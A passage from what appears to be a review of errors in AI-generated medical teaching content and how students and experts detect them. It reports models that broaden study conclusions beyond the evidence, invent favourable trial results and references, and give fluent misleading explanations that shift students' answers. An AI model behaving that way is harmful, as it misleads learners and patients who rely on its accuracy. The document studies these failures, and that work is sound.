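Some errors fall outside this theory because they depend on something the user had in mind but did not write. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones from someone who meant landlines. In a medical question, the missing information is often the patient group.

Suppose that 70% of patients with a disease need treatment X, and the other 30%, who have a particular mutation, need treatment Y. A student asks, "What is the treatment for this disease?" If the model's probabilities match the patient numbers, X gets 0.7 and Y gets 0.3. Always answering X would be right for 70 patients in 100. Answering X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time would be right for only 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). X is therefore the best short answer. "X, or Y if the patient has the mutation" would be right for every patient, but the student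 did not ask for a condition.

Most programs add some randomness when they pick the next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 1, the model in this example would answer X 70% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, to 0.49 and 0.09, and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises X to 84%. At 0 the answer is always X. A model can therefore have learned both treatments and still rarely mention Y.

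The same thing can happen when a teacher asks for cases. The chance that ten real patients chosen at random would all need X is about 3%. If the teacher asked a model for ten cases, one at a time at a temperature of 0.5, the chance would be about 19%. Zouakia and colleagues found that the mix of generated patients did not match real disease patterns, and this may be one reason for the mismatch.

The calculation is a simplified illustration. A model's probabilities depend on how often texts mention a treatment, which may differ from how many patients need it. Lecture notes that give only X would push its share above 70%, while research papers about the mutation would raise Y's share. Many chat programs also write long answers with room for exceptions.

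A student can avoid these omissions by naming the patient group, but a beginner may not know which patient features matter. Models do not reliably ask for the missing details, as Braitsch and colleagues found with their blood cancer cases.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

A model can also drop a condition stated in the text it was given. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise 100 abstracts from general science journals, 100 from medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Not every model received every text, but repeated tests with different prompts and settings produced 4,900 summaries.

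They then compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the original. A summary counted as broader if it did any of the following:

- It turned a result about particular patients or numbers into a statement about a whole category.
- It changed a past result ("reduced") into a present fact ("reduces").
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also gave the weekly doses and reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo.

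Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries had one, first with a prompt that simply requested a summary and then with a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

| Model | Extra broad conclusions per 100, plain request | With the accuracy instruction |
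|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

The accuracy instruction made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

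These figures measure how broad the claims were, not how many were false. A change from "reduced" to "reduces" is often harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether other evidence supported the broader claim. They suggest that post-training may cause the broadening, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident statements that apply widely. They did not test this. The low rates for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that a model can summarise research without broadening it much.

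### Old rules in the training text

When a guideline changes, the textbooks, articles and lecture notes that taught the old rule remain. The 2017 McDonald criteria, for example, had years to spread through teaching material before the current revision appeared. A model's training data may therefore contain the old rule far more often than the new one.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, identified 512 questions from systematic reviews on which the medical consensus had changed. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. Guan and colleagues' questions each offered the current rule, the outdated one and two other wrong answers. When GPT-5 chose a wrong option, it picked the outdated rule 84% of the time.

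Models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly at the date their training text ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in that text. If so, a model can get a new rule wrong even if the guideline came out before its training ended. The models did much worse still when asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, which suggests that they do not reliably link a rule to its date. One weakness of the study is that language models extracted the guideline changes and wrote the questions.

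A withdrawn recommendation may be especially hard for a model to correct, because there may be no new one to replace it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from urothelial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the bladder or urinary tract. In 2024 the European Association of Urology suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients whose cancer had spread. It removed its recommendations on the drug in 2025, after US approval for this use was withdrawn. A model that had learned the 2024 version could recommend the drug and cite the trial evidence that once supported it, making the outdated advice more convincing.

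Web search can help models find a new guideline, which is usually online, but it doesn't always improve their results. When Guan and colleagues connected models to search tools, the change in results ranged from a 3.15% loss to a 14.14% gain. A search can also return the old guideline, or pages that still repeat it.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* that finding the right document is not enough either. They collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

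The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and was clinically correct on 91.6%, but fully included only 77.9%. At least 13.7% of its answers were therefore correct but incomplete, and a reviewer checking only for correctness would have passed them.

Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It fully included 58.5% of the changes. Its answers often left out a critical condition, described the wrong patient group or misstated the strength of a recommendation. Only 5.9% of its answers still contained outdated advice. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. So when the prompt included the new guideline, outdated advice caused few of the failures, and most of the incomplete answers were missing part of the new guideline.

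Some of the missing details were minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The sample was not random, so the proportion may differ in the full set.

### Advice that leaves out a necessary step

The clearest measurements of omission come from clinical advice, not teaching material. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, covering ten specialties, including neurology and haematology. For each case, the specialists approved ten variants with extra or altered details that should not change the advice, giving 1,100 cases.

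A panel of 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A high score meant that leaving the action out could harm the patient, and a low score meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

The latest version of Wu and colleagues' study, from July 2026, covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice directly. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any of the systems.

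Models leave out some advice they could have given, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole reason for the omissions. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete recommendations in the prompt, the general models did better, although the prompt contained no new medical facts. The same prompt made the clinical tools do worse, possibly because their developers had already written detailed instructions for them.

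Every system also did worse on the variants of the cases, even though the right advice was the same. To provide specialist nuance, a model has to ignore irrelevant details as well as act on relevant ones.

The omission figures probably overstate the problem in some respects. Another language model compared each answer with the doctors' ratings, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not treat as part of the question. The doctors on the panel worked mainly in academic hospitals, where practice can differ from that in other settings.

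The study tested advice, so it does not show how often a generated teaching case or explanation omits something important. A shorter explanation may suit a first-year student even if leaving out the same details would be dangerous in a clinic.

*Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* (2025), a much smaller comparison that Heydari and Alavi summarise in their review, used only a small number of cases. Six of the eight AI systems it tested overlooked contraindications, the reasons a particular patient should not have a drug. Pharmacology teachers worry about this kind of omission.

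### Errors of reasoning

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Doctors who examined the errors that remained attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to gaps in knowledge. The paper defines "hallucination" as any output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported in a way that could affect a clinical decision, so the figure includes much more than invented content.

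*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes a test case with such an error. ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood-pressure drugs, can cause a dry cough. Models attributed a patient's cough to the drug even though the timeline in the prompt ruled it out. Checking whether the patient started the drug before the cough began would have prevented the error, and that takes no rare knowledge. This is a single case, but it resembles the example of treatments X and Y. In both, the usual association prevailed over a detail about the patient.

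Better evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so about three-quarters of its errors disappeared. The instruction adds no medical facts, so the model must already have had what it needed to avoid those errors. General-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models with extra medical training. However, several of the medical models were based on small, early versions of Llama, so the gap does not show that medical training is useless.

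These findings are consistent with Kalai and colleagues, who also describe errors caused by a poor model rather than a lack of data. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning can solve that problem because the question contains all the information needed to answer it, but it cannot recover facts the model never learned, such as a birthday or the result of a small trial subgroup.

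How much each cause matters depends on the task. In one part of their study, Kim and colleagues gave models the text of 20 published hospital cases and asked them to order the events, interpret test results and suggest diagnoses. Most of the facts were in the prompt, which left more room for errors of reasoning than for gaps in knowledge. When a teacher asks for a question on a recent trial without supplying the paper, gaps in knowledge have more room to cause errors. The doctors who examined the 20 cases agreed only modestly on how to classify the errors, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The range of 64% to 72% is therefore a rough estimate of how often reasoning was to blame, and it should not be applied directly to exam questions that models write from memory.

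### What newer models have improved

Newer models have filled many gaps in factual knowledge, judging by GPT-5's higher score than GPT-4 on the radiotherapy exam. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning, since exam scores do not separate reasoning from knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning errors can fall sharply when a capable model works through a problem in steps, as many recent models now do without being asked. These models still make mistakes that do not come from inventing facts, as GPT-5.2 did on the stroke vignettes by Fagundes and colleagues.

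Progress on outdated rules is less clear. In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 did no better than the older GPT-4.1, which chose the current rule 71.1% of the time. Newer models make better use of an updated guideline when they are given it. Zeng and colleagues found that the three versions of GPT-5.6 fully included 75.9% to 77.9% of the changes, compared with 50.7% to 67.5% for the 11 open-weight models, most of them older. But the gap between recognising a change and fully including it was not significantly smaller for the strongest version of GPT-5.6 than for the weakest.

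In several model families that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, the newer models overgeneralised more in their summaries than the older ones. They tested the newer models in March 2025, and models released since may behave differently. In the NOHARM study, tools that search medical sources had the lowest omission rates, so the results do not show how much of the improvement would come from a newer model alone.

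If a student's question leaves out relevant details about the patient, better medical knowledge will not make up for them. The response has to include either a request for those details or the conditions under which the answer applies.

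## Can educators and learners spot the errors?

An error in teaching material does less harm if someone notices it before a student learns it. Often only the student can catch it, because many students ask language models for explanations that no teacher will see.

### Final-year students and ten answers from GPT-3.5

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (2025), Waldock, Lam and colleagues tested final-year students at Imperial College London in January 2024, about eight weeks before their final exams. During a revision lecture, the students saw ten exam questions with GPT-3.5's answers, five of them right and five wrong. They judged each answer anonymously and gave a reason, and 148 of them let the researchers use their responses.

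On the median question, 61% of the students judged GPT-3.5's answer correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 56% when the researchers left out students whose reasons were vague or inaccurate.

The 56% covers right answers as well as wrong ones, though some later papers quote it as the share of AI errors that students catch. On average, 71% of students recognised each wrong answer as wrong (range 59% to 83%), but only 57% recognised each right answer as right (range 47% to 64%).

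One likely reason is that the question "Did GPT-3.5 answer this correctly?" led students to doubt the answers. Students who study alone aren't asked this, so they may catch fewer errors. The share of students who responded also fell from 98% on the first question to 59% on the last, and those who continued may have been more confident.

The students relied on medical knowledge. They named a specific pathology test in 62% of their accurate reasons, a blood marker in 24% and a symptom in 14%. Asked what earlier learning they had used, they named taught modules in 46% of responses, outside resources such as question banks in 33%, and the school's own online material in 21%. In 72% of comments about the most useful official teaching, students named the pathology course or interactive case sessions built around questions. These are students' own impressions, and Waldock and colleagues did not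 test whether such teaching helps students detect errors.

*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a 2026 survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 75% of students knew that models make mistakes and 72% said they would not trust the output blindly. But this general awareness is not enough for a student to identify which answers are wrong.

### What students' approval measures

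Farrag and colleagues had both student opinions and expert reviews of the leukaemia simulations to compare. After their sessions, 102 students rated the model against traditional teaching on eight points, such as ease of use and realism. The average score was 3.41 out of 5, where anything above 3 favoured the model.

Students' ratings were not clearly related to the quality of their sessions. Students whose sessions passed on accuracy and safety rated realism 3.15 on average, compared with 2.86 for those whose sessions failed. Students whose sessions failed on clinical reasoning gave higher ratings than the others for confidence (3.47 against 3.11) and diagnostic skills (3.68 against 3.24). Chance could explain all three differences. DeepSeek V2 had the highest average satisfaction of the models, but only 52% of its sessions passed on accuracy and safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest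 satisfaction and the highest pass rate, 77%.

The study shows that a good satisfaction score is weak evidence of accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a moderate link between satisfaction and quality. The survey also did not ask students whether the content was accurate, so it does not show that they looked for errors and missed them.

Students had few reasons to suspect errors in the sessions. Reviewers found the patient's story plausible in 97% of sessions, but judged the drug information accurate enough in only 60%. Some sessions cited MORPHO, a leukaemia trial, with invented favourable results for the drug gilteritinib. The trial was negative, but a student who looked up the name would have found that the trial exists.

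In *Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Radiology Education* (Chapellier, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), thirteen radiology trainees in Switzerland, Italy and Belgium read entries from a standard casebook, each listing the main possible diagnoses for a finding on a scan. They then read ChatGPT-4o's text on the same findings and rated their trust in it at an average of 4.3 out of 5.

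They also ranked the casebook, the model's text and their own clinical experience by usefulness. The casebook came first with an average rank of 1.7, against 1.8 for the model's text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The four junior trainees ranked the model's text first in 66.6% of cases, while the nine advanced trainees did so in 22.1%. Both groups gave the model's text 4.3 for trust.

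Chapellier and colleagues suggest that juniors may have liked the clear, structured text, been keener on AI, or been less able to see what was missing. The study cannot separate these explanations because no expert checked the text for errors. The results for brain and spine imaging also suggest that trust scores are not very informative. Trainees ranked the model's text first in 28.0% of these cases, less often than in any other subspecialty, but their average trust was again 4.3.

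Learners do worse on tests of finding errors than their ratings of trust suggest. Chapellier and colleagues cite a survey in which 137 general practice trainees tried to identify hallucinations in ChatGPT-4o's answers and were right 55.0% of the time on average. Students may also be rating a teacher's work without knowing it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, students rated the feedback highly for clarity and usefulness, but saw it only after teachers had corrected it.

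### How teachers check, and how far specialists agree

Teachers in that course read the comments before release, while others check material in class. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* (2026) describes groups of students who presented AI-generated cases while teachers corrected the errors and explained the reasoning. Students said that without this review they might have learned wrong information. For exam questions, one expert may decide alone, as with most of the pathology questions that Ould Ismail and colleagues studied.

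Some errors are visible only to a teacher who knows the specialty well. The biochemistry article also cites a set of generated eye cases, with hallucinations in about one in six. In one case, the findings from gonioscopy, an examination of the eye's drainage angle, contradicted the described corneal swelling. Each finding is believable on its own, so the reader has to know that they conflict to spot the error.

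Specialists can also miss errors that they know enough to spot. In *When expertise fails* (2026), residents were more likely than experienced dermatologists to recognise that an image of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, was AI-generated. Once they knew the image was artificial, leading experts readily named biologically implausible features, such as the absence of white hairs. This suggests that diagnosing a disease and looking for flaws are separate tasks, and a specialist who reads a generated vignette for its diagnosis may also overlook a flaw. The study used only one image, so it does not show that expertise makes people worse at recognising generated images.

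Reviewers looking for flaws often find different ones. The two specialists in the dental study by Abozaed and colleagues agreed poorly on total scores (0.30). At least one of them gave less than full marks for clinical accuracy to 27 of the 162 cases (one by Claude, 11 by Gemini and 15 by Qwen). Only six of these cases were marked down by both specialists, and the other 21 received full marks for accuracy from one of them.

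Almost all of the lower ratings were 4 out of 5, so the specialists disagreed about small faults. They had also not practised together on sample cases. In Hu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, two experts trained together and agreed on how to apply the criteria before scoring 20 medical records written by students. Their agreement was 0.79.

Agreement among Farrag and colleagues' three reviewers was 0.83 on a similar scale. Two of them agreed almost perfectly, but each agreed less well with the third, a teacher of clinical pharmacy. All three co-wrote the study and helped develop its scoring rules, so outside reviewers might agree less.

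Agreement also depends on how much the material varies. *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?* (2025) reports agreement of 0.97 on ten AI-generated scenarios but only 0.67 on established ones. The established scenarios scored higher (median 94 against 78.5), and the middle half of their scores fell between 93 and 95. When scores are this close together, as they also were in the dental study, slight differences of opinion lower the agreement figure. Even so, a teacher cannot assume that a second specialist would flag the same cases.

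### Why an omission is harder to notice

A reader can check a false statement directly, but to notice an omission, the reader has to know the missing exception and remember it at the right moment. A reviewer who has never heard of the molecular groups in endometrial cancer can check every word of the invented sentence about PORTEC-3 and find no mistake. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) proposes checking a text claim by claim, but an omission leaves no claim to check.

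Readers notice omissions more easily when they have something to compare the text with. The radiology trainees, who had just read the casebook, commented that ChatGPT-4o sometimes left out diagnoses that were in it. The teachers who found missing safety information in the pharmacology feedback were marking answers to their own course's questions.

Reviewers can count what a generated clinical note leaves out by comparing it with the original record. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from generated clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A teaching case that a model wrote from a short prompt has no original record, so reviewers can't check it for omissions in this way.

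Omissions were nevertheless the most widely reported fault in the review by Zouakia and colleagues, but reviewers may have found only the obvious ones, such as a case with no drug history. A case can also score well for "completeness" despite important omissions. In the dental study, the score measured whether a case covered the sections the prompt had requested, so a case could get full marks without mentioning the exception that changes the treatment.

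Reviewers may also disagree about whether something is an omission, since that depends on the student's level. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would introduce false statements and omissions into the same texts and count how many of each readers found.

### What automatic checking achieves

A teacher could also ask a language model to check the text. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, drawn mainly from a company's internal medical encyclopaedia. Half of the texts were correct, and half contained one factual error that medical professionals had marked. The models had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, locate it.

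He and colleagues scored the first task with F1, which combines the share of wrong texts that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Three medical professionals averaged 0.75, and the best model without extra help scored 0.71. A program that called every text wrong would score 0.67, because it would flag all the wrong texts and be right half the time.

Most models' main weakness was flagging correct texts as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 91% of the wrong texts, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 75% of the correct ones. When several copies of the model discussed the texts, they flagged 98% of the wrong ones and about 83% of the correct ones. He et al. suggest that such discussions reward a copy for proposing a new error but not for agreeing that a text is sound.

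On the harder task of locating errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 83% of them and the professionals found 66%. But more than half of Gemini's flags were on correct texts or pointed to the wrong place, compared with a quarter of the professionals' flags. A teacher who used the model would catch more errors but spend much more time checking correct sentences.

The models recognised fabricated misinformation more easily than errors in encyclopaedia articles. This matters for teaching material because generated explanations read more like encyclopaedia articles than rumours. He and colleagues also note that outdated information is hard to detect because the text remains plausible. Their error categories do not include omissions, so the results don't show whether a model can find them.

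The test was harder than ordinary checking because the researchers had removed every text that seven leading models all classified correctly. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, especially when they have a source to compare with. GPT-5.6 Sol had one when it recognised nearly all of the guideline changes in the test by Zeng and colleagues.

MedFact showed that models check texts better when they have a source. When DeepSeek-R1 received three related texts from the same collection, it still flagged 87% of the wrong texts, and the share of correct texts it wrongly flagged fell from about 75% to 49%. General medical literature and guidelines helped less, probably because the search often returned passages only loosely related to the text being checked.

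Models can also apply a fixed marking scheme. In Hu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 and the two experts scored the same 20 student records, and the model's agreement with the experts' average was 0.89. But checking a record against a list of required items is easier than deciding whether a new teaching case is medically correct.

Readers can do a simple check by opening the references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 answered 203 orthopaedic exam questions and got 44 wrong. The researchers checked the references for those 44 answers and for 44 of the correct ones, and found invented or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the correct ones.

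Half of GPT-5's wrong answers came with accurate references, so checking references alone would miss them. If the 15.9% rate of bad references holds for all 159 correct answers, about 25 of them would have a bad reference, along with 22 of the wrong answers. A student who rejected all 47 would be left with 156 answers, of which 22 (14%) would be wrong, compared with 22% without the check.

### How many flawed items get through

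The effect of a check depends on how many errors it misses and how much sound material it rejects. Suppose a teacher reviews 100 generated questions, of which 10 are flawed, and rejects 6 of the flawed questions and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 76 questions the teacher accepts, 4 are flawed, or about 5%.

The check roughly halved the share of flawed questions, from 10% to 5%, but 18 of the 24 questions the teacher rejected were good. The teacher judged 78 of the 100 questions correctly, whereas someone who accepted them all would have judged 90 correctly. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a useful check look worse than no check.

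The next table applies the rates from two studies to the same 100 questions. The students' rates are the averages from the test by Waldock and colleagues, and the models' rates come from MedFact. XiaoYi is a Chinese medical model that had three related texts to consult.

| Checker | Flawed questions caught, out of 10 | Sound questions rejected, out of 90 | Flawed share of accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
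| Teacher in the example | 6 | 18 | 5% |
| Final-year students | 7 | 39 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 67 | 4% |
| XiaoYi with related texts | 8 | 28 | 3% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the students and the models judged different material. They show, however, that catching more errors may not make the accepted material much cleaner. DeepSeek-R1 would miss only one flawed question, but it would accept so few sound ones that 4% of the questions it accepted would still be flawed.

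The quality of the original material matters at least as much. In Dal's exam written by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 40% of the questions had major errors. If 40 of the 100 questions were flawed, the same teacher would miss 16 of them and accept 48 sound ones, so a quarter of the accepted questions would be flawed. If only 2 of the 100 were flawed, about 1% of the accepted questions would be.

A second teacher with the same skill could help. If the two worked independently and dropped every question that either rejected, they would miss an average of 1.6 of the 10 flawed questions instead of 4. They would also lose about 32 sound questions, and 2.7% of the remaining questions would be flawed. But this assumes that a teacher is equally likely to miss every flaw. If the 4 questions that the first teacher missed all leave out an exception that neither teacher knows, the second teacher will accept them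 too.

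## What do the errors do to learners?

A flawed text can lead a learner to make a worse decision while using it, and it can leave the learner with a false belief. The outdated sentence about multiple sclerosis, which required evidence of damage at different times, could do both. A student who has it open while working through the case of the 29-year-old woman will probably miss the diagnosis. That effect may end when the student closes the page, but the student may also remember the rule and apply it to a real patient a year later.

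Most experiments have measured only the decisions students make while the AI text is still visible. A student who takes a wrong answer from the screen has not necessarily learned it, so these experiments cannot show whether the error will last.

### Misleading explanations for junior students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundation courses but had not yet started their main hospital placements. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. One group saw only the questions, another also read a correct AI explanation for each, and the third read a misleading one for each.

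The researchers made the misleading explanations wrong on purpose. Many went from accurate premises to a false conclusion, and they matched the correct explanations in length and format. Solan (2026) gives the results in *Study*, a news report on the trial.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
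| Share of wrong answers that were the option the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The two-point gain from correct explanations was not statistically significant, but the loss from misleading ones was. The last row shows that the misleading text steered students towards the wrong answer it promoted. Students given this text got 91% of the questions wrong and chose the promoted answer in 70% of those cases, or about 64% of all questions. Students without explanations chose the same answer about 20% of the time. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students picked the promoted answer, compared with 42% on the less persuasive ones.

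Reading an explanation made students more confident, whether the explanation was right or wrong. The trial also measured confidence calibration, or how well a person's certainty matches how often they are right. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when their answers were right than when they were wrong. Those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not use their doubts to decide which answers to check.

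The harm may not be as large in ordinary study. Every misleading explanation was entirely wrong, which is rare in real AI text, and Teng and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect. The questions were also very hard for these students. The group without explanations scored almost exactly 20%, which is what guessing would give if each question had five options. Students who are guessing have no knowledge to help them reject a bad argument. The trial tested only decisions made with the explanations in view, so it does not show whether students still believed the false ones the next day.

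### What an explanation adds to an answer

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases, which gave 3,855 decisions in total. For each case, students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73% of cases, and divided the points again. They earned more money when they put more points on the right drug.

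All the students saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and a randomly chosen half also saw its reasons. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an explanation to a recommendation. It cannot show how the students would have done on a second attempt without AI.

When GPT-4o was right, students who read its explanations put 93.7 points on the right drug, compared with 87.4 for those who saw only the recommendation. When it was wrong, they put 9.4 points on the right drug, compared with 14.3. Explanations therefore added 6.3 points when the model was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong, an average gain of 3.3 over all cases. (Another draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 instead of 6.3 and 4.9, so quoted figures vary.) If these effects held at other levels of accuracy, explanations would help on average whenever the model was right more than about 44% of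 the time.

That average combines students who gained a lot with students who could only lose points. The table shows the points on the right drug after the advice, split by whether the student's own first choice was right.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
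| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Students who had first chosen the right drug gained almost nothing from a correct explanation and lost 14.4 points from a wrong one. For them, GPT-4o would have had to be right about 96% of the time for its explanations to do more good than harm. Students who had first chosen the wrong drug gained about 14 points from a correct explanation, and a wrong one could not lower their scores much. Students cannot use this result to decide when to read an explanation, because they would need to know already whether their first choice was right.

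Khanna and colleagues also worked out how reliable the students took GPT-4o to be. Suppose a student gives a drug 30 points and GPT-4o then recommends it. If GPT-4o is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, each of them gets a 6.75% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 0.82

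The student should therefore move to 82 points. A student who moves to 90 is treating GPT-4o as if it were right about 84% of the time.

By this measure, students who read explanations treated GPT-4o as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73%. Students who saw no explanations also trusted it too much, at 83.9% and 75.8%, so most of the excess trust came from the recommendation itself. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Explanations made the bias somewhat worse and also made students more certain of their final answers when GPT-4o was wrong.

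This is probably because a language model explains right and wrong answers equally fluently. Khanna and colleagues give the example of an explanation that links a change on a heart tracing to a heart attack. It sounds just as authoritative if the patient really has pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can cause a similar change. The researchers expect more capable models to be more persuasive whether they are right or wrong, although they tested only GPT-4o. More capable models are also wrong less often, so the total harm could still fall.

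Half of the students saw GPT-4o's advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty made the harm worse. The totals suggest a more favourable reading, because students who saw probabilities with an explanation put more points on the right drug than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6 against 7.3). The randomised trial in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) suggests that a plain disclaimer may do little.

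A model can also give a wrong explanation for a right answer, as ChatGPT-3.5 did on breast radiotherapy. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested how such mismatches affect people reading chest X-rays with AI help. They performed worse when the AI gave correct advice with an explanation full of errors, and factually correct explanations led them to agree with wrong advice.

### Laypeople, students and doctors

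Neither experiment included experienced doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) did include them. In its first part, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program gave a verdict on each photograph, and was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could interpret images.

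The program influenced accuracy more when it explained its verdict. With an explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With the verdict alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanation added about 5 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss, close to the 6.3 and 4.9 that Khanna and colleagues found in medical students on a very different task.

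Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that laypeople also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. GPT-4V rarely invented signs. It more often cited textbook warning signs, such as an irregular border, that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph.

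In the harder second part, 153 primary care doctors typed their own diagnoses for photographs of many skin conditions. Wrong AI advice made no significant difference to their accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. Explanations by GPT-4V also brought their confidence more into line with their accuracy, the opposite of what happened to Teng's students.

The doctors' steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, since they had to name the condition from a photograph with no history or examination. Comparing them with the public is also unfair, because the public only had to choose between two options.

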